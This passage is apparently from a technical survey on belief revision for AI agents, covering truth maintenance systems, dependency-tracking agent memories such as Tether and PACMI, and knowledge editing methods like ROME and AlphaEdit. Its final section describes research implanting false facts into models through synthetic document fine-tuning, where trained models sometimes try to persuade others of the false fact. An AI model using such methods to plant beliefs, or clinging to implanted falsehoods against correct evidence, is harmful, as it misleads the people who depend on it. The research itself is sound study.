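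Nogoods are hard to remove. According to de Kleer, removing one means restoring all the more specific nogoods it had made redundant, and may affect the label of every claim in the store. The agent should therefore not record a nogood when K merely expires. It can leave K out of the set of assumptions it currently relies on, and put K back after a successful check. Neither step changes any label. The agent should record a nogood when a key is revoked, because a revoked key will not become valid again.

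### What the two systems cost

Doyle says that when no justification in his system has an out-list, the time for an update grows no faster than the cube of the number of claims that the justifications mention, and is usually far less. With out-lists, the time grows exponentially in the worst case. De Kleer adds that a single contradiction can set off a long series of others, with some claims switching between IN and OUT many times before the labels settle.

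The assumption-based system does its work earlier, when it computes labels. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, but De Kleer considered the system practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, because a label lists only the smallest environments and a small nogood rules out all the larger sets that contain it. His argument works when most claims have few independent lines of support.

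An assumption-based truth maintenance system fails when a conclusion needs many premises and each has several sources. Suppose that a release requires ten checks, and that either of two tools can confirm each check. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one tool per check, and each is a smallest environment, so the label for "ready to release" has 1,024 entries. With twenty checks it has over a million. Doyle's system would record the same facts in 21 justifications for ten checks and 41 for twenty.

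De Kleer used the extra information in programs that find faults in electronic circuits, where the assumptions are that each component works. At least one of them must be false, and the program has to compare many possible explanations before it decides what to measure next. The release agent mostly needs to know what it may rely on now, so Doyle's system suits most of its store better. The agent could still compute a full label for a few important conclusions before it acts on them. The label {K, S}, {A} shows that no single failure would remove the support for V. Once K is gone, the label {A} shows that the release depends entirely on the audit, which might be a reason to ask for a second opinion.

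Both systems rely on the reasoning program to use one node for each claim. If the agent stores "L may be published" and "L is cleared for release" as separate nodes, withdrawing the support for one leaves the other IN. This is easy to prevent in a program that writes its claims in a fixed code. An agent that writes them in English has to recognise paraphrases, which is one of the main problems for versions of these systems built on language models.

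### The dispute over keeping reasons

Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent should keep track of its reasons. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, distinguishes two positions. The foundations theory, which truth maintenance systems follow, holds that an agent should keep track of its justifications and give up any belief that no longer has one. The coherence theory holds that the origin of a belief doesn't matter, and that the agent should keep its beliefs consistent, make them fit together, and change as few as possible when it gets new information.

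The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). On his view, a person may go on believing something until a particular reason to doubt it appears. People rarely remember why they came to believe something, and experiments have found that they often keep a belief after the evidence for it turns out to be worthless. If the foundations theory were right, they would have to abandon most of what they know. Harman thought that people shouldn't try to remember all their reasons, because the mind has limited room. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes his principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities".

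Gärdenfors added that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most beliefs stay justified whether or not anyone checks. He concluded that "the benefits are, by far, outweighed by the costs" of keeping track of justifications. He also thought that an entrenchment ordering already contains the reasons for beliefs. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing his hat, the ordering can ensure that an agent that stops believing it is raining also stops believing that Oscar is wearing his hat.

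Doyle replied to both arguments. Gärdenfors had given no figures for the work of keeping reasons, and had not compared it with the work of maintaining an entrenchment ordering. Just reading one standard representation of an ordering can take time that grows exponentially with the number of stored beliefs. The ordering also has to change as the agent draws new conclusions. Doyle could not calculate how much work these changes take, but he argued that if an ordering contains all the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date should take about as much work as keeping the reasons up to date.

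Doyle's reply about Oscar's hat matters more for the release agent. Gärdenfors had discussed Spohn's definition, on which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second. Doyle showed that this definition fails when a belief has several independent reasons, as V does. If the agent gives up K, A still supports V, and if it gives up A, K and S still support V. By the definition, none of the three is a reason for V. Yet the agent needs to know about all of them, or it will not notice when V has lost all its support. Doyle left open whether a better definition could avoid the problem.

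*Change in View* seems to require the opposite of a truth maintenance system, but Doyle pointed out that such a system can imitate it. The builder gives each believed claim an extra justification with an empty in-list and a single item in its out-list, "someone has directly challenged this claim". The claim then stays IN until someone challenges it, even if its original reasons are gone. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proved the two theories mathematically equivalent. Equivalent methods can still differ greatly in what a builder has to write down and how long an update takes, so the proof doesn't settle which method to use. For the release agent, "V follows from K and S" is much easier to record than V's position in an ordering of everything the agent believes.

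Pollock and Gillies argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that a theory of belief change has to take into account the arguments that support beliefs, including the ways those arguments can fail, and not just the beliefs and their logical relations.

### Which of Harman's premises apply to software

Harman argues from the limits of human memory to a rule about what to believe. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, criticises this type of argument, which infers that a method is the rational one because its rival is too hard. Even someone who accepts the inference must reconsider what is too hard when the believer is a program.

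When a software agent draws a conclusion, it can record the premises and read them back unchanged years later. Many memory products lose the premises, but only because their designers chose to store conclusions without them.

Storage is not scarce either, although space in the prompt is. If an agent has 1,000 derived claims, each with two justifications of about 30 tokens, the justifications total about 60,000 tokens. Storing them on disk takes roughly a quarter of a megabyte, which costs practically nothing, but in a prompt they would crowd out the task and probably distract the model. Harman's warning about clutter therefore applies to the prompt but not to the store. A program outside the model can keep the justifications and do the relabelling, so only the result has to go in the prompt, such as "L may be published; this rests on the audit alone, since the key was revoked in April".

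An agent's working facts are less stable than most everyday beliefs, for which Gärdenfors's premise that justifications seldom fail may be true. If a conclusion needs five independent claims, each with the 180-day half-life assumed earlier for K, the chance that all five still hold after 90 days is about 18%.

Harman's rule of keeping a belief until there is evidence against it also assumes that such evidence would reach the believer. Someone who is wrong about the way to the office soon finds out, but an agent may not discover that it is wrong about a signing key until a customer complains.

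Harman has a stronger case when a belief's reasons are missing than when they have been refuted. The team's procedure for recovering a lost key may have no recorded justification, because the engineer who explained it left before the agent began to keep such records. Doyle's system, applied strictly, would label the procedure OUT, just as it does V after the loss of both K and A. But V has lost its support, while nobody has found anything wrong with the procedure. The agent can give the procedure the extra justification that Doyle described and keep it IN until someone challenges it, with a note that its source is unknown. The agent should not do the same for V, because it would then still believe, after the key and the audit had both failed, that L may be published.

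## Withdrawing conclusions that rest on a failed claim in agent memory

A truth maintenance system needs the reasoning program to supply every justification and report every failure. An agent that learns from conversations gets this information in a much less structured form. It may read in one line of a pasted build log that a library depends on a key, and learn months later, from a message about something else, that security staff have revoked the key. In 2026 several research groups adapted the classical methods so that a language model identifies such dependencies in ordinary text and a program follows them.

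### A failed key and the library built on it

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the release agent's. In session 1, a user pastes a list of components in which the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which is signed with the key onyx v4. The assistant checks all three, they pass, and it stores the results. In session 23, the user mentions in passing a security notice that revokes onyx v4. In session 29, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse v2. A search for grouse v2 finds its stored pass result but nothing about onyx v4, because neither the request nor the result mentions the key.

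In this chain, the key is the root and the library is downstream. Security notices name the root because the failure happened there, but people mostly ask for things downstream. Checking for contradictions between old and new entries doesn't help, because a notice about a key doesn't contradict a verdict about a library.

A more capable model would not solve the problem either. Two memory stores might differ only in whether they record the revocation of the key onyx v4. If a search returns the same entries from both, and none of them concerns the key, the model reads the same text and has to decide the same way. It will therefore either publish the library when the key has failed or hold it back when the key is still good. The agent can avoid both mistakes only by checking grouse v2 again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

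### How Tether withdraws a verdict

When an agent reaches a verdict, the facts behind it are usually in view, because the user has just pasted them or the agent has just looked them up. When a failure arrives, the verdicts that depend on it are long out of view. The memory that Wang and colleagues built, Tether, therefore records dependencies when it writes a verdict and follows them when it reads one:

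1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten older entries related to it, then writes new entries. When it records that an object passed a check, it also lists the exact versions on which the verdict rests. The entry for grouse v2 lists aspen v3, and the entry for aspen v3 lists onyx v4.
2. When the user mentions the revocation, the model marks onyx v4 as failing. It doesn't need to know what depends on the key.
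3. When a request arrives, a program searches the whole store for bad versions. A version is bad if its own verdict is negative or unsettled, or if the store mentions a higher version of the same object. The program withdraws every passing verdict that leads to a bad version through any number of links.
4. The agent sees each withdrawn verdict as unsettled, so it checks grouse v2, finds that it fails and holds it back.

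The third step, a reachability pass, takes about 0.07 milliseconds and doesn't call a language model. Like a retraction, it doesn't turn a passing verdict into a failing one. Tether repeats the pass at every read instead of saving the result. When Wang and colleagues saved withdrawn verdicts in the store, the rate of unsafe publications downstream of a failure rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The writing model was reading values that had not been stated in any session, and it left more failed objects marked as passing. Existing memory products are less reliable at read time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* and found none that enforced revocation in every case.

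The rule about higher versions is a precaution, since a new version does not prove that the old one has failed. Because of this rule, Tether withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct. A successful check doesn't cancel the rule, so the agent has to recheck the same object the next time it needs it.

### Results on FALLOUT

Wang and colleagues tested Tether on FALLOUT, a generator of simulated histories about software, research data and manufacturing. In the main test, they asked the agent to publish 2,903 objects across 60 histories. Every memory system received the same recorded conversations, and the researchers told the agent to reuse what its memory established and check the rest. The plain fact memory in the table is Tether without the links. A-Mem stores messages as notes and links related notes. The flush withdraws every stored verdict as soon as anything fails.

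| Memory | Objects with an upstream failure that the agent published | Checks per object |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain fact memory | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain fact memory with flush | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With plain fact memory, the agent published 844 of the 1,364 objects that had an upstream failure, while with Tether it published 4. The publication rate with plain fact memory rose from 55% one link away from the failure to 71% at three or more links. Wang and colleagues also looked at objects the agent judged from an outdated verdict without checking. It published 645 of 657 when its prompt contained nothing about the failed ancestor, and 199 of 318 when the prompt did mention it. Showing the entire store to both the writing model and the agent lowered the overall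 rate only to 25%.

A-Mem and Graphiti did fairly well because the agent checked almost everything instead of relying on them. In a variant of the test, Wang and colleagues told the agent to rely on its memory. It then published 37% of the objects that had an upstream failure when it used A-Mem, 26% when it used Graphiti and 12% when it used Tether.

The flush is as safe as Tether but needs 32% more checks, and an agent that keeps receiving news of failures would end up checking nearly everything. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected loss from a similar reset in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*. In their example, one project may have a finished implementation, another may have a valid audit receipt, and a joint release needs both. A notice then invalidates the receipt. If the agent leaves its plan unchanged, its expected loss is 1/4, where 1 means getting all three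 projects wrong. If it withdraws only the receipt and whatever depends on it, the loss is zero. If it also resets the implementation, the loss is 1/8, because it repeats finished work in half of the possible histories.

### When the links are missing

In the main FALLOUT test, users stated dependencies in the same message that asked for the check, and Tether's writing model recorded 99.8% of them. In another version, users stated some dependencies in a separate session. When that session came before the check, the writing model recorded 84% of the links, and the agent published 9.4% of the objects with an upstream failure. When it came after the check, the model recorded 66% of the links, and the agent published 22.1% of those objects. The model missed more links in this version because it had to connect a dependency to a verdict from another session, which it might not have in view. The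 agent published 1 of 370 objects with an upstream failure when the whole chain was on record, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

Plain fact memory was still much worse, at about 60%. Wang and colleagues suggest attaching links to the entries that record the dependencies, so that the writing model doesn't have to find a matching verdict. The release agent could do this with S, which already records that L is signed with K. They advise an agent that cannot risk a single bad publication to check everything until the links are reliable.

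The writing model also has to detect the failure. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a weaker model, Tether missed some links and did not record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. The agent then published 30% of the objects with an upstream failure, compared with 78% with plain fact memory. In a replay of 24 real security advisories for Go software, Tether prevented every downstream publication when the user forwarded the advisory and asked for a new check. When the user mentioned only a range of affected versions in passing, the agent published about two thirds of the affected versions themselves, with both Tether and plain fact memory.

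*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. A language model classifies each utterance in a conversation, for example as an observation, a hypothesis or a revision, and a program maintains a map of which arguments rest on which. The paper proves that a search of this map finds exactly the arguments with a recorded path to a withdrawn premise, in time proportional to the size of the map. The proof does not cover links that the language model failed to record.

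Their map can also keep separate arguments for the same claim. The release agent could enter V twice, once as a conclusion from K and S and once as a conclusion from A, and withdrawing K would then affect only the first entry. Tether keeps one verdict per object version, with a single list of everything it rests on, so it would withdraw V even though A still supports it. The usual result would be an unnecessary check. FALLOUT doesn't measure these extra checks, because its objects pass only if everything they rest on passes.

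### Four validity states in PACMI

A passing verdict that has lost its support, a decision already made and a fact that newer evidence has replaced should not all have the same status. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, a project with the same lead author as Tether, distinguish four validity states:

- **Active** memories can support an answer about the present.
- **Needs verification** applies to a memory that rests on something that has changed.
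- **Historical only** applies to a memory kept mainly for questions about the past.
- **Superseded** applies to a memory that newer evidence has replaced.

In the PACMI example, an agent's memory about Hotel X supports a claim that the agent has used in a decision. The agent then learns that the hotel has sold out for 10 January. A language model identifies the memory that this news replaces, and PACMI marks that memory as superseded. A program then follows the links, and the link types alone determine that the claim, reached by a "supports" link, needs verification and that the decision, reached by a "used by" link, becomes historical. In the release agent's case, if K were revoked, it would be superseded, V would need verification, and last week's decision to publish L would be kept as history.

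PACMI keeps the text of every memory and uses each memory's state to rank search results. It ranks active memories higher for questions about the present, and historical and superseded ones higher for questions about the past. This avoids a fault in one comparison method, which had a language model rewrite outdated entries in place. That method answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

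Over 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best comparison method made 29. Most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without that step, PACMI made 50 errors instead of 3 on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions. Switching off the cascade raised the total only from 3 errors to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had six older memories and the search returned five entries, so the new evidence usually reached the answering model with or without the cascade.

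Human annotators supplied the dependency links in PACMI, and every case had the same chain of two links. PACMI therefore shows only how an agent could use a record of dependencies. FALLOUT tests whether an agent can build one, which is harder.

### How much lineage to keep

After an agent corrects a fact in its memory, conclusions it drew from the old version can still mislead it. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, found that leaving such conclusions in memory lowered the accuracy of later answers from 99.6% to 90.7%. But in their tests, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction, so it is unclear whether an agent needs to record every dependency or only some.

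Their answer uses the idea of a certificate. Suppose that an agent reaches a conclusion by applying a rule to several inputs. A certificate is a subset of those inputs whose values are enough to force the conclusion, whatever the values of the other inputs. Let B be the claim that a second outside audit cleared L, and suppose that the team publishes L if A or B holds. The smallest certificates depend on which audits the agent can rely on:

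| A | B | May L be published? | Smallest certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Yes | {A} and {B} |
| Holds | Fails | Yes | {A} |
| Fails | Holds | Yes | {B} |
| Fails | Fails | No | {A, B} |

Suppose both audits hold and the agent records only the link from A. If the second auditors withdraw their report, the agent has nothing to repair, because A alone still determines the answer. If the first auditors withdraw theirs instead, the agent follows the link, reapplies the rule to both inputs and finds that B still supports publication. It must now record a link from B so that it will notice if B fails too.

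Under a simpler test, the agent would record an input only if changing it alone would change the conclusion. With both audits in place, neither input passes, so the agent would record no links. Doyle found the same fault in Spohn's definition of a reason.

For V's original justifications, the smallest certificates are {K, S} and {A}, the same two sets that de Kleer's system puts in V's label. That system keeps every such set, but Chae and colleagues show that one certificate is enough to trigger repairs. Their proof assumes that the agent applied its rule correctly, that the rules and dependencies stay fixed, and that every repair uses all the inputs and records a new certificate. So an agent can leave some inputs out of the links it follows, but it must still be able to find them when it makes a repair.

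They tested this with 50 simulated histories, each containing 24 facts, six of them wrong at first. An agent drew conclusions from the facts, and a program later corrected the errors. For each conclusion, a language model recorded only the memories that it judged to be material support. With chains of five conclusions, the resulting graph reached 50–51% of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact. Across chains of one to five conclusions, it reached 95–100% of the conclusions that needed repair. Random graphs with the same number of links, and equally accurate and complete, reached about two thirds of them. The graphs based on changing one input at a time reached 83–85%. When the agent made the repairs during the task, graphs that kept certificates had nearly the same final accuracy as the full lineage, with 44–57% fewer repeated derivations.

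These savings depend on redundant support. Chae and colleagues also tested MemoryAgentBench, where a question may require finding a person, then the person's country, then the country's capital. Every link in such a chain matters, so almost none can be left out. Selecting links can also use more tokens than it saves. In the simulated histories, one model used about 100,000 tokens per history to select links and saved only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair.

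It makes sense for the release agent to keep the full justifications, which take up little storage, and to use certificates to decide when to recheck V. The full justifications also show when only one source still supports V.

### Deriving the conclusion again

An agent must notice that a conclusion has lost its support and then work out what to believe instead. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) measures these two steps separately. Let m be the share of changed conclusions that the agent fails to notice, r the share of repaired conclusions that are right, and a the share of unrepaired conclusions that are right. The agent's overall accuracy on changed conclusions is (1 − m)r + ma, so noticing a change improves accuracy only if r is greater than a.

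In one test, a memory stores a person's "important contacts", defined as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period, and the person then changes the definition. A memory that never detected such changes gave the right value 7.5% of the time. Another detected nearly every change and used the language model Qwen3.5-9B to derive the value again, but it was right only 6.7% of the time. Recomputing the value with an exact program gave the right answer at least 91% of the time for each of the four open-weight models tested.

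The models had trouble because they had to select and count records spread over many months. Most of the gap disappeared when they wrote programs to do this. Claude models also came close to exact recomputation when given all the relevant records. The release agent should likewise rerun the signature check after a change, instead of asking a model to infer the result from old notes.

Recording which entries a conclusion came from doesn't cover every change that could affect it. A new meeting may be a reason to add someone to the list of important contacts, but the list was made before the meeting and so has no link to it. The agent also needs to check whether new evidence changes its existing conclusions.

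### Models that abandon supported conclusions

An agent without a dependency record has to rely on the language model to work out which conclusions still hold after a claim is withdrawn. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this with a selection task in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*. The model chooses the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one example, the scores are 7, 9 and 5, and the candidate with 9 has priority. The researchers then withdraw the statement about priority and ask again. The candidate with 9 is still the right choice because 9 is the highest score. In other cases, the candidate who had priority doesn't have the highest score, so the answer should change.

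Ten open-weight models all answered the initial question correctly. After researchers withdrew some of the support, the models' average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer had to change but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. The models often dropped the conclusion along with the withdrawn support, much as an agent might drop V after learning about K and forget the audit.

Asking the models to write a short line of reasoning before answering raised accuracy on unchanged answers from 46.7% to 74.5%, while accuracy on the cases that required a change fell slightly to 91.8%. In some of the remaining errors, the models reasoned as if the candidate who had lost priority were no longer eligible. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less. In five of the models, when they answered without written reasoning, this instruction raised accuracy on unchanged answers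 by 8.6 percentage points on this task and by an average of 3.2 points across this and three other datasets.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a task, almost eliminated the problem on the selection task. All five models that Park and colleagues trained scored at least 98.8% when the answer should have stayed the same. But on three other sets of reasoning problems, the models trained on the selection task improved by only 2 to 6 points on average in such cases. They may have learned how that task works more than how to reassess evidence.

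The problem was also much worse in some models than in others. When the answer should have stayed the same, Qwen3-14B scored 17.1% before fine-tuning and Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.1%. All ten models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the averages may not apply to the much stronger models that many agents now use.

### Models that carry on after support has failed

The opposite error appeared in NAQD-Env (Abouzahra, 2026), a set of simulated planning tasks. A model sees a list of prepared actions, the premises each action depends on, and a policy for responding to changes. After each new event, such as a correction to a supplier's certificate or the withdrawal of a permission, the model chooses one of eight options for every action, including proceeding, verifying, declining, withdrawing and resuming.

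Three open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters withdrew at most 6% of the actions that had just lost their support. Llama-3.1-8B withdrew nothing in the main comparison. The models also kept proposing actions that earlier events had already ruled out. None wrongly withdrew any of the 34 actions that still had another source of support, but a model that rarely withdraws anything will pass that test without checking for other support.

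Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the better models on the selection task, so differences between models cannot fully explain the two results. In the selection task, the withdrawn statement directly supports the single answer the model has just given, and the model has to name a candidate. In NAQD-Env, an event may name a premise several links away from an action, and the model has to review several actions under a long policy. A model that reacts to the most prominent information, without tracing what each conclusion rests on, could plausibly abandon its answer in the selection task and continue with its plan in NAQD-Env.

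The scoring also makes the contrast look larger. NAQD-Env counts verifying or declining an action as a missed withdrawal, even though either may prevent harm. Qwen2.5-7B often did one or the other. It proposed an unsafe action in 31–50% of its episodes, compared with 78–95% for the other two models, but it completed less useful work. Long instructions and a limit of 384 output tokens may also have caused some of the errors.

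A follow-up, *Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026), fine-tuned four versions of Qwen2.5-3B on examples with the correct decisions. The fine-tuned models withdrew 46–86% of the actions that had lost their support. One version was trained on the original examples, none of which included an alternative source of support, and it wrongly withdrew 26 of the 34 actions that still had other support. The other three were trained on a set that included such alternatives, and each wrongly withdrew none or one.

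When someone revoked a permission, the three versions trained on the richer examples were better at withdrawing other permissions that depended on it, but worse at keeping independent ones. In one set of tests, they kept 6 to 9 of 18 independent permissions, while the version trained on the original examples kept 12. Each version came from a single training run, and the richer set differed from the original in several ways, so the cause of each change is uncertain.

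NAQD-Env gives the model an explicit list of dependencies, which a program can follow without error, so an agent that already has such a list has little reason to use a language model for this step. The model is more useful for finding the dependencies. A builder should test the whole system for both kinds of mistake. For the release agent, a tester can revoke K while A still holds and confirm that V survives, then withdraw A and confirm that V is withdrawn too.

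## Changing beliefs held in a model's weights

Withdrawing a claim from the external store does not change what a language model learned in training. Suppose the release agent's model learned that library L's licence lets anyone redistribute it, and L's owners have since changed the licence. The agent may act on the old licence even though its store has never mentioned it. The developers can put a correction in the store, for the model to read in its prompt, or they can change the weights. Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact in the weights without changing the rest of what the model has learned.

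### How ROME rewrites one fact

The classic method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, which build up a vector for each token. The researchers tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". When they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, such as "Space Needle", the probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. They then kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its original value. Restoring the vector at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points by itself. Most of the effect came from the layers' feed-forward parts, each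 of which is a pair of matrices that processes every token separately.

ROME treats the second matrix of such a pair, W, as a store of keys and values. (These keys are vectors for looking things up and have nothing to do with signing keys.) The first matrix turns the subject's name into a key, and W turns the key into a value, a vector that carries facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes W so that the subject's key k produces a new value v:

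W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

- **k** is the subject's key, averaged over several texts that end with its name.
- **v** is the new value. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" while still describing the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
- **C** is the sum of xxᵀ over the keys x that other text produces, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. It shows which directions the layer's keys use most, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia.
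- **Λ** is the gap between the new and the old value, scaled so that W′k equals v exactly.

The change has rank one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. C limits the damage to other facts by putting most of the disturbance where there are the fewest facts. Suppose the layer holds ten other keys, nine equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), and the subject's key is (1, 1). ROME then shifts each of the nine values by 10% of the gap v − Wk and the tenth by 90%. A formula without C would shift all ten by 50%, and the sum of the squared shifts would be 2.5 instead of 0.9.

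Its successors can make many edits. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), solves for a batch of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers, which allowed about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods. *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the change to the null space of the protected keys, meaning the directions those keys do not use. Multiplying the change by any protected key therefore gives zero, so the value stored for that key stays the same.

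In practice, few directions in a large model are completely unused, so the method treats rarely used ones as empty. In the example above, it might treat the second direction as empty, which would leave the nine common values unchanged but move the tenth by the whole gap. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured this leakage in Llama-3-8B and found that it grows with the number of edits and often exceeds MEMIT's. The restriction can also weaken an edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that if the subject's own key lies mostly in heavily used directions, the projection removes most of the change.

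### Ripple effects

Researchers usually test an edit in three ways. Efficacy, or reliability, is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it gives that answer to paraphrases of the prompt. Specificity, or locality, is how often answers to unrelated questions stay the same. On one standard set of questions, the editing method ROME raised efficacy in GPT-2 XL from 22.2% to 99.8%.

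An edit can pass all three tests and still leave the model with inconsistent beliefs. If Berg replaces Adams as prime minister of a country, here called Norland, the answer to "Where was Norland's prime minister born?" should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these changes ripple effects, introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to measure them, and found that editing methods often miss them. *SUIT* (2025) reports the accuracy of two methods on 100 separate edits about well-known subjects. The example questions here are about Norland.

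| Type of question | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Logical generalisation | Which country does Berg lead? | 18.8% | 21.0% |
| Composition through the new answer | Where was Norland's prime minister born? | 25.6% | 48.2% |
| Composition through another subject | Who leads the country where the river Aal rises? | 0% | 0% |
| Another name for the subject | Who leads the Republic of Norland? | 13.1% | 100% |
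| Preservation, for an edit that adds an official language | Which other languages are official? | 7.4% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject | What is Norland's capital? | 22.0% | 59.7% |

AlphaEdit protects old knowledge much better than MEMIT, but neither method gets the model to apply an edited fact when a question starts from another subject. This is partly because of ROME's design, which attaches the new value to one subject's key, while a question about another subject produces a different key. For the same reason, an editor has to change "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately, as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes.

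### What realistic tests found

The near-perfect scores for efficacy depended partly on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct questions they had answered wrongly, one question at a time, and then asked the questions in the ordinary way. Six methods averaged a 38.5% success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added module, reached 1.2%.

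The usual tests gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it produced each new one, and stopped it at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8b decide where to stop, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some of the edited models gave the right answer and then kept going, such as by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over or adding something false. The low scores therefore overstate how often the new fact was missing, although an agent that uses the whole output as its answer would still get a bad answer.

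Tests with negated sentences raise more doubt about what an edit changes. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models so that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue became English instead of French. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the edit itself used the negated sentence, the models again answered "English", whether or not the question contained "not". All nine editing methods failed on negated questions on all four datasets, and all did much worse when the models were asked whether the new fact was true or false. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit mainly links a name to a word. A developer who tried to edit in "L's licence is not permissive" might therefore make the model more likely to call the licence permissive.

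Retraction is also a problem for such methods. ROME has to write a new value, so it can replace Adams with Berg but cannot withdraw Adams without naming a replacement. A developer could use "unknown" as the new value, but the model would then learn to link Norland with the word "unknown" rather than lose its reason to believe the answer is Adams.

### Thousands of edits in a row

A model needs repeated edits to stay current. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a model edited repeatedly with the editing methods ROME or MEMIT slowly loses earlier edits and unrelated facts, then breaks down. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, neither method succeeded on more than 0.2% of the edited questions. A form of fine-tuning succeeded on an average of 40.5% across three models, but preserved at most about a fifth of the answers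 to unrelated questions.

AlphaEdit lasts longer. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests with 2,000 edits and got similar scores for efficacy, generalisation and specificity. In longer runs, performance held up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Even at 2,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on questions about neighbouring subjects had dropped from 89.5% to 69.0%. Although the method is meant to fix isolated facts, they also found that large-scale editing made models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests.

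Newer methods have moved the limit much further. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two methods that remained stable over 20,000 edits and found that both use a step they call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the method computes a gradient, a vector that shows how the layer's output should change. It then subtracts the average of all the gradients so far and divides by their standard deviation. Performance collapsed when this step was removed. When it was kept, later edits worked better if the model had already been through the earlier ones, because the averages had become more accurate. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how slowly the gradients drift, the changes stay limited in size and interfere with each other less and less. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports better results than those two methods on most measures,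 over streams of about 20,000 single edits.

The number of edits is therefore a weaker objection to editing weights than in 2024. But these long runs mostly test whether the model recalls the edited facts and leaves other facts unchanged. A model could pass these tests after 20,000 edits and still draw few of the conclusions that follow from the edited facts. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still found a large gap between performance on questions about an edited fact and on questions about facts connected with it.

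### Facts implanted through synthetic documents

A model learns most of its facts by seeing them in many kinds of text, and synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a chosen fact for granted, and developers train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts, using 24 false facts and mostly Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, the researchers trained on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

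They measured how deeply the model believed a fact by testing whether it used the fact in related tasks, kept it under challenge, and represented it in its internal vectors the way it represents true statements. One fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believes this should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three measures. Prompted models did well on the related tasks but often gave up the fact when another model argued against it. Models trained on the documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model that it was true.

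Plausibility strongly affected how well the training worked. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers could not find a linear pattern in the model's internal vectors that separated true claims from more plausible false ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended.

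This success has a drawback for an agent whose claims may have to be withdrawn, because a belief that survives four rounds of argument will do so even when the argument is correct. In terms of revision theory, training on documents gives a claim high entrenchment regardless of the evidence for it. That might suit a stable fact, such as how a file format works, but not K, the claim that the signing key is valid, which security staff can make false in a minute.

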